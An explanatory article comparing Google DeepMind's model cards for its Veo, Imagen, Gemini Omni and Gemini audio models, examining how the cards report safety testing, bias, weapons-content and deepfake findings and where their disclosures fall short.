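# Google DeepMind's model cards for its video, image and audio models

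## What the cards are and which models have them

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, publishes short documents called model cards for its AI models. A model card describes a model's inputs and outputs, how its developer trained and tested it, what it does badly, and which safety measures come with it. Many of Google's cards cover general Gemini models, which mostly produce text. A smaller group covers models for other media. Veo and Gemini Omni make video, Imagen and the Gemini image models make pictures, and the Gemini audio models take in and produce speech. These models pose risks that text models don't, such as convincing fake videos of real people, and the cards are the natural place for outsiders to check what Google tested before release.

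Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a short, structured record of its intended uses, its data and its measured performance, with results broken down by group so that a good average could not hide bad results for some people. One of their worked examples was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, which has an error rate because its answers can be marked right or wrong. Generated video can't be marked that way, so a video generator's card has to rely on human judges for quality and largely on prose for safety.

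Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) opens with its purpose, which is to give developers "essential, summarized information on models", with overviews of known limitations and mitigations. Google adds that it may update a card, for example when it has new evaluations of an improved model. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), published three days earlier, has the same opening. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) leaves out the mention of developers and adds "safety performance" to the list of contents. The change means little, since Google uses the two wordings interchangeably. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) has the wording that includes safety performance, and its safety section is two sentences long. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) has the older wording.

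The cards are short summaries. The Veo 3 card has four numbered pages and the Imagen 4 card has six, several of them taken up by charts. Both cover model information, training data, hardware and software, evaluation of quality, intended use and limitations, and safety, in that order. The paragraph on Google's own AI chips is practically identical in the Veo 3, Imagen 4, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Omni Flash cards. It even includes the same remark about training large language models, which is odd in a card for an image generator. Some of the general Gemini models also have a much longer technical report. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card, for instance, refers readers to a section of the Gemini technical report for details of the architecture.

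### The cards in the index

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page listed 53 cards on 23 November 2026. Thirteen cover models that generate video or images or that work with speech. Only three of these (Veo 3, Veo 3.1 Lite and Imagen 4) are under the heading for generative models. The other ten are in the Gemini list, among the general models.

The names are also confusing, because Google markets its Gemini image models as "Nano Banana". In the results tables of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Nano Banana is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Image. Fortin and Alessio (2026), in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, call Gemini 3.1 Flash Image "Nano Banana 2". Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite)* covers the smallest model in the family.

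| Card | Output | Date in the index | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Video with sound | 13 January 2026 | Earlier version: 23 May 2025 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Video with sound | 8 April 2026 | Based on Veo 3 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video with sound | 27 August 2026 | Earlier version: 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Video | 5 November 2026 | Newest card in the index |
| Imagen 4 | Images | 20 May 2025 | No later revision listed |
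| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Images | 26 September 2025 | Shares a card with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Images | 20 November 2025 | Based on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Images and text | 26 February 2026 | Based on Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Images and text | 30 June 2026 | Based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Images | 6 October 2026 | Listed under its product name |
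| Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio | Speech and text | 15 April 2026 | Flash Live and text-to-speech; earlier version, for Flash Live alone: 26 March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | Speech and text | 26 August 2026 | Live Translate, Transcribe and Transcribe Live; earlier version, for Live Translate alone: June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Audio | Speech | 24 September 2026 | Live, Live Extended Thinking, and two text-to-speech models |

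Two further cards cover Lyria 3 and Lyria 3.5, which generate music. The table also leaves out the *Gemini 2.0 Flash* card, a borderline case from the Gemini list, which gives text as the model's output and images as an experimental extra.

The index gives one link per card and, for cards that Google has revised, only the date of the latest revision. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* web page was dated 19 May 2026, but by November the index listed it as 27 August. The Veo 3 card's current date, 13 January 2026, is the day Fortin (2026) announced an update to Veo 3.1 in *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*. The index has no separate row for Veo 3.1 or for the model in Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*.

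A revision can change which models a card covers. In June, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) covered one translation model, which took audio as input. By August the document had become Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which covers three models. Two of them produce only text, and the translation model now accepts text as well as audio. The August version is marked "Published: August 2026" and does not mention the June version. Any claim about a card's contents therefore needs the version's date.

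### Separate models and variants of Gemini

Google built Veo 3 and Imagen 4 as standalone models. Both use latent diffusion, in which the model starts from random noise in a compressed representation of an image or clip and removes the noise step by step to produce something that fits the prompt. Neither card names a parent model, so each briefly describes its model's own training data. The Veo 3 card lists audio, video and images, with captions that several Gemini models helped write. Google DeepMind filtered out unsafe captions and personal information. For Imagen 4, it also removed AI-generated images so that the model would not learn their flaws.

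Cards for variants of Gemini models are different because they rely partly on the parent model's card. The card for Gemini 3 Pro Image lists Gemini 3 Pro under "Model dependencies" and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture, training data, distribution channels and acceptable use rules. The rest of the card mainly covers image quality tests, limitations and safety. The audio cards leave more to the parent's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the card for a model that holds spoken conversations, also refers readers there for the known limitations and the risks and mitigations. The August 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Audio does so for the safety policies as well.

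If the image model grew out of Gemini 3 Pro, its card can reasonably refer to the parent's card for training data, since that data is part of the image model's history and copying the description would add nothing. Relying on the parent's card works less well for anything that comes with the new kind of output. Google DeepMind did add model-specific limitations to the Gemini 3.5 Live Translate card: the model's voices may shift after a long pause, or it may stick to one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Readers would be unlikely to look for these limitations in a general model's card. The Flash Live card of March 2026 has no such additions, although that model also generates speech.

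A model's name does not reliably show which model it is based on. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is based on Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is based on Gemini 3 Flash. A full account of Flash Image takes three documents, because Google DeepMind relies on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most severe risks.

There are exceptions among both the separate models and the variants. Veo 3.1 Lite belongs to a separately built family, but its card refers readers to the Veo 3 card for nearly everything, including its safety approach. Gemini Omni Flash has Gemini in its name, but the May 2026 version of its card doesn't name a parent model. In that card, Google DeepMind describes it as a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on audio, video, images and text, and says it combines Gemini with Google's generative media models, but doesn't specify which ones.

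### Who runs the safety tests, and what they decide

The two cards of May 2025 divide safety testing into the same four parts.

Google runs development evaluations while building a model to guide that work. For Veo 3, it designed them internally, drawing on internal and external benchmarks, and used them to set a baseline and then improve on it. For Imagen 4, it used them to check for violations of content rules, such as violence, hate and sexualized images.

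A group outside the development team writes and runs the assurance evaluations. This matters because a team that has spent months tuning a model against a test will tend to do well on that test whether or not the model has become safer. According to Google DeepMind, the assurance evaluations for Imagen 4 cover content safety, including child safety, and representation, meaning how the model depicts different groups of people. Google calls the assurance work for Veo 3 "independent review". The testers are independent of the development team, but neither card identifies them as being from outside Google.

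In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model break its rules or fail. According to the model cards, Google DeepMind used both internal and external specialists to red team Veo 3, but for Imagen 4 it used internal specialists and other participants recruited inside the company. It used the findings for both models in its mitigations and in designing further tests.

The Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body within Google DeepMind, decides whether to release a model. It reviews the results of the other three parts and, for Veo 3, also shapes safety strategy. Neither card specifies how bad a result would have to be for the council to hold a model back. Some of Google's tests do have a pass mark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, for a general model, reports that the model met the required launch thresholds for child safety, which expert teams had set.

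All of this concerns the model by itself. Google separately reviews the applications that contain the model, and someone who uses Veo through a Google product is also subject to filters that the card barely describes.

The template has since changed. In the Gemini 3 Pro Image card of November 2025, the four parts are training and development evaluations, human red teaming, "Trust Assurance Evaluations" by people outside the development team, and "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release. The card no longer names the council. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card, from four months later, lists three entries. It drops assurance evaluations and replaces human red teaming with "Human Evaluations" by specialist teams, though Google DeepMind mentions red teaming in general terms just above the list. The Omni Flash card of May 2026 also omits assurance evaluations, but it restores human red teaming, now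 by specialists from outside the development team, and adds automated red teaming, in which software probes the model at scale.

Google introduces each of these later lists with "included but were not limited to", so it may have run a test that is missing from a list, but the reader has no statement that it did.

### Content rules, severe risks and watermarks

Most of this testing is about content safety, meaning whether outputs break rules on what a model may produce. The Gemini image cards and the Flash Live card list the same six kinds of forbidden content: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google wrote the list for Gemini as a whole, which is why it includes medical advice even though that isn't the main concern with an image generator. The list does not include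 impersonation of a real person's face or voice.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. As of that report, the framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google has revised the framework several times since May 2024.

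A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a threshold in that framework at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds mitigations. Passing content safety tests does not imply that a model is below every CCL, or vice versa. For example, an image model that contains no useful information about weapons could still produce abusive pictures on request.

The cards repeatedly list SynthID, a watermark, as a mitigation. Google DeepMind embeds it in generated text, images, video and audio. People cannot perceive the watermark, which is designed to resist tampering, but anyone with access to Google's detector or to Gemini can check a file for it. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* announcement, all audio from that model is watermarked. SynthID does not prevent harmful outputs, but it can help people who later receive a file and check it for the watermark.

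## Veo 2 and Veo 3: safety tests on a video model

Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) came out on 11 April 2025, six weeks before the Veo 3 card. The main difference between the models is that Veo 3 generates speech and other audio, while Veo 2's clips are silent. Large parts of the two cards are identical, which makes the changes easy to find. Google revised the Veo 3 card in January 2026, but the comparison below uses the original text of 23 May 2025.

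Both cards describe the tests of video quality in detail. For Veo 2, Google showed people clips for 1,003 prompts from MovieGenBench, a test set published by Meta, and stated the resolution and length of each model's clips. For Veo 3, Google DeepMind used the same 1,003 prompts, another 527 for video with sound, and 355 pairs of images and text to test how well the model animates still pictures. It also named the competing models. The safety results have none of this detail, and neither card gives the number of prompts in a safety test or the share of outputs that broke a rule.

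| | Veo 2 card, 11 April 2025 | Veo 3 card, 23 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | "Low violation rates" in all policy areas, with filters on | Violations and potential abuse found; "specific issues" mitigated before launch |
| Unfair bias | No result | Skew towards lighter skin; some terms wrongly tied to particular groups |
| Self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity | Low risk | Little evidence of risk |
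| CBRNE | Low risk | Limited capability |
| Deepfakes | Possible, but worse than those from dedicated tools | Same wording |
| Red teamers | Internal specialists and recruited participants | Internal and external specialist teams |
| External evaluations | Independent groups of experts | No entry |
| Link to technical report | Yes | No |

Neither card mentions the Frontier Safety Framework, even though weapons and cybersecurity are among the risks it covers.

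Google also wrote a longer technical report on each model. Both reports are undated and have the main title *Veo*, but the Veo 2 report is subtitled "a Video Generation System" and the Veo 3 report "a text-to-video generation system". The Veo 3 report contains most of what is publicly known about how Google tested the model, but the Veo 3 card unfortunately doesn't link to it. Google reused much of the Veo 2 report in the Veo 3 report, often changing only the version number.

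### Content safety results without a rate

A violation rate is the share of test prompts for which a model produces something the rules forbid. Prompts written to trick the model will produce more violations than a sample of what ordinary users type, so a rate of 2% could be good or bad depending on the prompts. Google calls the rates for Veo 2 "low" but gives neither the figures nor what it counts as low. One outside check is roughly consistent with that description. *AssurAI* (2025) tested Veo 2 for a Korean safety dataset and found extremely unsafe output to be rare, but the scores were based on a single frame per video and varied with the type of prompt.

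Google measured the Veo 2 rates with safety filters on both user inputs and model outputs. This is a fair way to test what customers will see, but it shows little about how the model behaves without filters. The filters also depend on the customer, so a "low" rate under one set of filters may not hold under another. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the current documentation for companies that build on Veo, lists filter categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and dangerous content. Whether Veo will depict children depends on a setting that the developer controls and on an allowlist of approved projects. The filter against photorealistic videos of celebrities also has an allowlist.

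In the Veo 3 card, Google DeepMind reports that it found violations of its content policy and potential for abuse, and that it mitigated "specific issues" before launch. It doesn't identify the rules that Veo 3 broke or call the violation rates low. It also doesn't claim to have dealt with everything the testers found, and it gives no results from after the fixes.

Google may have found more violations in Veo 3 because the model behaved worse than Veo 2 or, as the technical reports suggest, because Google tested it more extensively. For Veo 2, Google used a set of adversarial prompts to test videos made from text, and did only exploratory red teaming on videos made from a user's image. For Veo 3, it used "scaled" sets of adversarial prompts for both kinds of input, did red teaming as well, and added deepfakes to the areas under test. Readers would need violation rates for both models on the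 same prompts to tell whether Veo 3 behaved worse.

Google almost certainly has numbers of this kind and chose to leave them out of the public Veo 3 card. While building Veo 3, it monitored violations with automated metrics, using a classifier that assesses the prompt and the video together. Google gives the example of the prompt "image of a pig", which is harmless by itself but becomes abusive if the resulting video shows a person from a marginalized group. It ran these tests on prompts designed to elicit violence, hate and sexualized content, and found that its mitigations "effectively reduced" violations in the final model, but it gives no before-and-after figures. Google also writes internal model cards before a release to record "critical performance and safety metrics" and to inform what it tells the public.

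Google points out in both reports that a model that refused every request would never break a content rule, but nobody could use it. Google therefore also optimizes Veo to follow users' prompts. To judge whether a low violation rate came with too many refusals of harmless requests, readers would need to know how often Veo and its filters refuse them. Google doesn't publish that figure or the violation rate.

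Harmless requests can also produce harmful videos. Google gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. It treats such accidents as one of the two main types of risk from Veo, alongside deliberate misuse. However, the content safety datasets it describes consist of adversarial prompts, which are useful for testing what a determined user can get past the safeguards, but not for measuring how often an ordinary user will get a harmful video.

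### What Google found about bias

To test for bias, Google uses Veo to generate 16 videos of people in each of 140 professions, or 2,240 in total. It then sorts the videos by the perceived skin tone, age and gender of the people in them. It looks at age and gender together because earlier image and video generators tended to make women look younger. It also uses the list of professions to check whether Veo follows prompts that specify the kind of person to show.

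The Veo 2 report describes this test but gives no results. The Veo 3 report adds one sentence stating that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt doesn't specify race, and the Veo 3 card repeats the finding. Google became more open, at least on this point, between April and May 2025.

The finding is hard to interpret without the distribution. A model that gave light skin to 55% of its doctors and one that gave it to 95% would both fit Google's description. Google also doesn't state its point of comparison. The model could be skewed relative to an even spread across skin tones, the world's population, or the people who work in each profession. Google reports no results for age, gender, or whether Veo follows explicit instructions about whom to show.

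The sample is large enough to support a published figure. If the 2,240 videos behaved like a simple random sample, the margin of error for a percentage of the whole set would be about two points. For a single profession, with 16 videos, it would be up to about 25 points, so Google couldn't say much about nurses or pilots. The test follows one that Google ran on Imagen 3, an earlier image model, for which it did publish the percentages for each band of skin tone.

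Besides the count, Google ran a smaller qualitative investigation. Its testers looked at whether Veo showed suitable people for a historical setting, whether it portrayed similar scenes differently depending on who was in them, and whether it linked certain people with negative scenes or actions. They found what Google calls semantic bias, where a term in the prompt makes Veo show a particular group for no good reason. Google gives no example of such a term. It had found the same problem in Veo 2 and included it in the technical report, but not in the Veo 2 card.

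Google responded less strongly to these findings than to the content violations. It mitigated some of the content problems before launch, but passed the bias findings to the model and product teams so they could develop better tests and mitigations. As far as the card and the report show, Google released Veo 3 with the skew.

### Self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity

These are strange categories for a video generator. In AI safety, self-replication usually means that a system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running, but Veo can only return a video. Google instead tested whether the videos could be useful for such purposes. Its three examples are tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, which could teach people to hack; viral content to raise money; and training data for harmful uses of robots. Google doesn't explain which example belongs to which category, but raising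 money is presumably relevant to self-replication because an AI system would have to pay for the computers it runs on.

For Veo 3, Google found "little evidence of risks in these domains". One reason is that Veo 3 is poor at rendering text, which many kinds of misuse require. A hacking tutorial, for example, needs legible commands on the screen. Veo 3 also tends to make small mistakes that reveal a video is fake. It is biased towards cinematic footage, with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles. Google argues that this makes it difficult to generate realistic coercive videos, such as ransom demands, because real ones would have lower production quality.

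This argument is sensible, but only for one model at one time. Bad text and visible errors are defects that Google has strong commercial reasons to fix. Once it does, they will no longer be reasons to think the risk is low, even if nobody has tried to make Veo better at anything harmful. The cinematic style may not last either, since filmmakers want to control the style of their clips. Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*, which announced Veo 3's successor in October 2025, advertises "greater narrative control". The low-risk finding for Veo 3 therefore can't replace a test of later versions.

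It's also unclear how much of the reasoning was new for Veo 3. Google had given the same reasons for Veo 2 in almost the same words, including the remark that the model was much better than earlier versions but still poor at text. The edits are tiny, such as dropping the word "consistently" from the statement that Veo 2 was poor at "consistently" generating text. Google may well have rerun the tests and found the same weaknesses, but it doesn't report how many videos it made or how it scored them, so readers can't tell whether the Veo 3 reasoning is based on new results.

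According to the Veo 2 report, Google had outside groups test the model, but no one did autonomous systems testing "given the modality". This seems right for a video generator. But since Google didn't test whether Veo could act by itself, the line about self-replication in the cards is best read as a judgement about the usefulness of Veo's videos.

### Weapons content, and the missing chemical and biological tests

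The Veo 3 card has a single clause on CBRNE threats, in which Google DeepMind reports that the model showed "limited domain specific capability". In the technical report, Google lists four kinds of content that it tested:

- Footage of radiological, explosive or missile attacks that could circulate as real events and cause panic, mistrust or copycat attacks.
- Educational videos with labelled cross-sections of radiological, nuclear, explosive and missile defence technology.
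- Side-by-side comparisons of different explosive compounds, and of the masses and configurations in which nuclear material can sustain a chain reaction.
- Demonstrations of how facilities store and contain radioactive sources.

Google reports that Veo 3 consistently failed to accurately depict radioactive materials, shielding, containment buildings, the inner workings of nuclear weapons, the effects of a blast, or missiles in flight. It attributes this to a poor understanding of the physics involved, and concludes that the model isn't accurate enough to "meaningfully assist bad actors in causing harm".

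None of the four kinds of content covers chemical or biological weapons. The list includes explosive compounds, but nothing on toxic agents, pathogens or laboratory work. Google's summary of the results also omits chemical and biological weapons, covering only radiological, nuclear and explosive content and "strategic delivery systems" such as missiles. The card's conclusion covers all five CBRNE areas, but Google has published no test of Veo 3 that supports it for chemical or biological weapons.

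Google did test Veo 2 on these subjects. The tests listed in that report covered basic knowledge of biology and chemistry, laboratory protocols, and instructions for single steps in an attack, such as operating a piece of lab equipment or making an illegal compound. Google found that Veo 2 had a poor grasp of chemistry and biology and was "highly unlikely" to help malicious actors in these areas. It may have relied on this result for Veo 3, or run the tests again and left them out of the report. If it relied on the older result, it should have said so in the card. The danger is probably small, since a video generator that gets basic laboratory science wrong would be of little use for teaching it. Still, the card is meant to tell readers what Google tested, and here it would mislead them.

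Fake footage of attacks, the first item on the Veo 3 list, raises a further problem. Google's conclusion is about technical accuracy, which matters if somebody wants to learn how a weapon works, but a fake video of a missile strike only has to look right to frightened people with no expertise. Google acknowledged this for Veo 2, writing that the model might excel at fabricating images or videos of weapons that seem plausible to nonexperts, and that people could use these to cause disruption. It was reassured that experts could easily debunk them. The Veo 3 report doesn't include this passage. Google does mention that Veo 3 draws missile launches and interceptions inaccurately, which would help experts spot a fake, but it doesn't report whether ordinary viewers were fooled. Panic can also spread faster than a correction, so the experts' ability to debunk fakes is only partly reassuring.

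### Deepfakes

Google calls deepfakes the "only capability of note" in its dangerous-capability tests of Veo 3. They come from the image-to-video function, which animates a picture supplied by the user and can turn a photograph of a real person into a video of something that person never did. In the technical report, Google calls Veo 3's deepfakes "quite good" but says that dedicated deepfake tools make better ones. The model card includes only the second point.

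Google argues that Veo adds little to the existing danger from deepfakes, because dedicated tools make more convincing ones and Veo offers less control over the result, "particularly with respect to speech". This kind of comparison is reasonable in principle, as a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have doesn't make the world much more dangerous. But Google doesn't name the dedicated tools or describe how it compared them with Veo. It also doesn't report whether viewers could tell Veo's deepfakes from real footage, which is arguably more important, because a fake that is worse than the best available may still deceive someone's relatives.

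The comparison also considers only quality and control, and leaves out convenience, which also matters. A specialist tool may take effort to find and learn, while Google puts Veo into products for the general public. People who would never bother with dedicated software may try a feature already in an app on their phone. To assess this, Google would have to estimate how many more deepfakes people would make, and neither report does.

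Google first made the remark about speech in the Veo 2 report, in the same words, about a model that couldn't produce speech at all. Veo 3 can, and this is the most important change for anyone making a deepfake, because a clip in which a politician announces something does more damage than a silent one. Veo 3's users may still have little control over what people say or how they sound, but the limitation is no longer absolute, so Google needed new evidence to repeat the claim and doesn't provide any.

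Google DeepMind adds in the card that SynthID can mitigate the risk "in part". When the Veo 3 card came out in May 2025, it was harder for the public to check a video for the watermark than it is now. *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026) reports that Google extended the Gemini app's verification tool to video only in December 2025. Google Cloud's celebrity filter should stop some deepfakes before anyone has to check them, but there is no filter category for private individuals.

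### Who did the testing

Google's accounts of who tested Veo 3 don't match. According to the card, specialist internal and external teams did the red teaming. In the technical report, Google describes "specialist internal teams and recruited participants", and later calls the work "internal red teaming". The recruited participants may have come from outside Google and be the external teams mentioned in the card. But the report's description is the same as the one for Veo 2, and for Imagen 4 Google recruited the extra participants inside the company. These documents don't reliably establish whether outsiders red-teamed Veo 3 before its release.

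Google also mentions "four forms of evaluation" in the Veo 3 report but lists only three: development evaluations, assurance evaluations and red teaming. The Veo 2 report has the same sentence and lists a fourth form, external evaluations. Most likely, somebody deleted that item for Veo 3 and forgot to change the number. The item is also missing from the Veo 3 model card.

Google said it gave independent groups from universities, civil society and business access to Veo 2 before its general release, and paid them for their time. It chose groups with expertise in areas such as societal risks, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, although Google DeepMind's experts were available to discuss methods and findings. The groups also shared their raw data, including their prompts and the model's responses. Some areas got only "high-level" attention.

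Google didn't name the groups or publish their findings, so outsiders can't check the results. The Veo 2 report does establish that people outside the company tested the model using methods they chose themselves. Google makes no such statement about Veo 3. It may have skipped external evaluations because the two models were similar, or it may have arranged them and not mentioned them. Skipping them would be a significant reduction in testing for a model that could newly generate speech.

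The remaining internal tests still have some value, because the assurance team keeps its test data out of both training and the development tests and shares only high-level findings with the people building the model. The Veo 3 card adds the word "independent" to its description of this work, which the Veo 2 card and both technical reports call only "governance and review". Nothing in the Veo 3 report suggests that the team had become more independent since Veo 2.

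### The January 2026 revision

The Google DeepMind index dates the current Veo 3 card 13 January 2026, and Google seems to have changed more than the date. The April 2026 card for Veo 3.1 Lite refers readers to the Veo 3 card for "acceptable usage", but the May 2025 text has no section with that name. The PDF version, Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026), links to the Veo 3 card at the same address given in the Veo 3 technical report, which suggests that the new version replaced the old one there. The May text doesn't show whether the safety results changed in January, and the criticisms above apply only to that text.

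It's also unclear whether the revised card covers Veo 3.1. Google updated that model on the same day but could have revised the card for another reason.

The answer matters more as Google withdraws the original models. Google Cloud lists 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for Veo 3.0 Fast, a variant of Veo 3. Veo 3.1 also has features relevant to the deepfake finding. Users can guide it with reference images, and Wong claims that the January update made it better than ever at keeping a character's appearance consistent between scenes. This is a product manager's claim, not a safety test, but if it's right, users have more control over the people in their videos. Google ranked Veo 3's deepfakes below those from dedicated tools partly because users lacked such control.

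## Veo 3.1 Lite and Gemini Omni: the video cards of 2026

Google released two more video generators in the first half of 2026, and its first cards for them contain fewer safety findings than the Veo 3 card of May 2025. Veo 3.1 Lite belongs to the Veo 3 series, and its card of 8 April 2026 consists mostly of links to the Veo 3 card. Gemini Omni Flash is a new model that can generate videos and edit existing ones. Its first card, of 19 May 2026, lists several kinds of safety test without giving any results, but it does disclose the model's worrying ability to change what people say in a video.

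### The one safety claim for Veo 3.1 Lite

In ten fields of the Veo 3.1 Lite card, Google DeepMind refers readers to the Veo 3 card. The links in Google's PDF lead to whichever version of the Veo 3 card is current, so if Google revises that card, it also changes what readers learn about Lite.

The only safety finding about Lite itself is that Google saw no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1, meaning that Lite did no worse in Google's tests.

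Testing a variant against an established model makes sense, since repeating every test for each variant would be expensive and probably wouldn't reveal much. But the comparison only helps readers who know how the established model did. Veo 3.1 has no card of its own, so unless Google added its results when revising the Veo 3 card in January 2026, readers can't tell from the comparison whether Lite matches a model with a good safety record or a bad one.

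Readers would also need to know what was in the test set. BGR's *Google Launches New Veo 3.1 AI Video Model And Improved Editing Capabilities* (2025) describes features that combine several images into a video, fill in the action between two images, or extend a clip. Veo 3.1 Lite also accepts images. A test that used only text prompts would miss any regression in how the model animates photographs, which is how people made deepfakes with Veo 3.

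The size of the test set also matters, because "We did not see" a regression is much stronger evidence after a large test than after a small one. Suppose Google ran 500 risky prompts through each model, and Veo 3.1 broke a rule on 10 of them while Lite broke a rule on 20. The violation rate would have doubled, from 2% to 4%, but the difference could still fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 5,000 prompts and the same two rates, the regression would be obvious.

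The metric is an overall violation rate, which could stay flat while sexual content became more common and violent content less common. Google also doesn't state whether it ran the comparison with safety filters on, and those filters could hide a regression in the model itself.

Finally, Google doesn't say how much worse Lite could have been before Google called it a regression. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one normally fix this margin before the trial, so that they can't look at the result first and then decide that the difference was too small to matter. Small differences can also add up over several releases. If Veo 3.1 had 10% more violations than Veo 3, and Lite had 10% more than Veo 3.1, Lite would have 21% more than Veo 3.

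### Numbers for quality but not for safety

Google was much more forthcoming about video quality:

| | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 |
| Test set | 1,000 prompts for text-to-video, 646 for image-to-video | Not described |
| Metric | Win rate | Not given |
| Result | 54.6% for text-to-video, 47.2% for image-to-video | No "safety regression" |

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's video beats its competitor's. Google gives the number of prompts, so readers can estimate the margin of error. If each prompt counts once and there are no ties, it is about three points for text-to-video and four for image-to-video. Lite is therefore probably better than Veo 3.1 Fast at making videos from text, and it is either slightly worse or about the same at animating images. Google doesn't explain how it handled ties, which could change the second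 conclusion, but it deserves some credit for publishing a win rate below 50%.

As Google words them, the two comparisons use different baselines. BGR reports that Google released Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast together in October 2025 as separate models, but Google may have used "Veo 3.1" in the safety claim to mean the whole family. If it meant the full model, readers can't tell whether Lite matched that model in both safety and quality. This matters because a weaker model may break fewer rules simply by failing to produce what the user asked for.

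### What the first Gemini Omni Flash card contains

Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced the model's release to paying subscribers worldwide in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's filmmaking tool. Users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app were to get it for free the same week. The model accepts text, images, audio and video. Users can edit a clip through a series of requests, for example by moving a violinist to a new setting and then changing the camera angle.

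In the model card, Google DeepMind promised to share quality results when it released the model to developers and business customers. The results would cover five areas: making video with sound from text, from images and from reference material; editing video; and generating images. The public therefore got the model before Google published any measurements of how well it worked. It isn't clear why the results had to wait for the later release. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a card for a general model with the same date in the index, has a table of benchmark scores and a link to the methods behind them.

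The Gemini Omni card lists human and automated red teaming but doesn't report what either found, and Google didn't promise to publish safety results later. Even a short statement would have helped, like the one in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card that the model met its launch thresholds for child safety. The Omni card also has no findings on bias, weapons, cybersecurity or deepfakes, all of which Google at least summarized for Veo 3.

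The card does describe some mitigations. Google filtered the training videos for safety and used varied synthetic captions so the model would represent a wide range of concepts more accurately. After training, it added filters and the SynthID watermark. Google's description of this approach links to a Frontier Safety Framework report on another model, Gemini 3 Pro. The captions may have been partly meant to reduce bias, but Google doesn't report whether people in Omni's videos still skew towards lighter skin, as they did in Veo 3's.

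The older results for Veo 3 can't fill these gaps, because they depended partly on that model being bad at text and physics. Google claims in the Omni card that the model can "simulate real-world physics", though it lists complex motion and perfectly accurate text as weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, the text of the Omni product page, advertises videos that "coherently connect text to what's happening". According to Agentpedia, a guide site for AI developers, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer told The Verge that Omni has "a lot" more world knowledge than Veo. Google should have published new tests, although none of this means that Omni can teach someone to build a weapon.

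Agentpedia also reports that, according to Google's help pages, Omni replaces Veo in the Gemini app. The Omni card is therefore now the relevant safety document for people who make videos there, although its first version has fewer findings than the Veo 3 card.

### Changing what people say

The most informative safety passage in the Omni card is two sentences at the end. Google says that the model "is capable of changing people's speech" when it edits a video. Google is restricting this ability "for now" while it works out how to offer it safely.

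The speech disclosure tells readers more than the general risks listed earlier in the card because it describes a specific capability of this model. The earlier risks, deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests, apply to practically any video generator. Someone could abuse the speech capability by taking a real recording of a politician and replacing only the words, keeping the face, the room and the gestures. Most of the clip would be authentic, so viewers would have fewer visual errors to notice than in a clip generated from scratch.

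Google had filters and a watermark in place, but evidently didn't consider them sufficient to release this feature. The decision to hold it back is good evidence that somebody's concerns affected the product. A list of tests can't show whether any of the tests had an effect on it.

The claim is also easy to check, unlike the one about Veo 3.1 Lite. A user can upload a clip of someone talking and ask for different words. If that worked even once, it would show that the restriction had failed or that Google had lifted it, though one failed attempt wouldn't prove that the restriction always works.

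Google doesn't explain how convincing the altered speech is, what its testers did with it or how the restriction works. The restriction could be a filter on requests, a switched-off feature or a refusal the model learned in training, and some of these would be easier to get around than others. Google also gives no conditions for releasing the feature, so outsiders can't judge whether a later release is justified.

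According to Google's launch post, users could make videos with their own voice through "avatars", digital versions of themselves that look and sound like them, but Google was still testing other edits that change "audio and speech". It can't have meant all audio, because one of its own examples adds harp sounds to a user's video. The post doesn't describe how Google checks that people only make avatars of themselves.

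On a help page for customers who use Omni Flash through its service, Artlist (2026) attributes the restriction to the risk of deepfakes. It says the restriction applies to "someone else's footage", which suggests that people might be allowed to edit speech in their own videos. Google makes no such exception in the card, and Artlist marked the entry as still to be determined.

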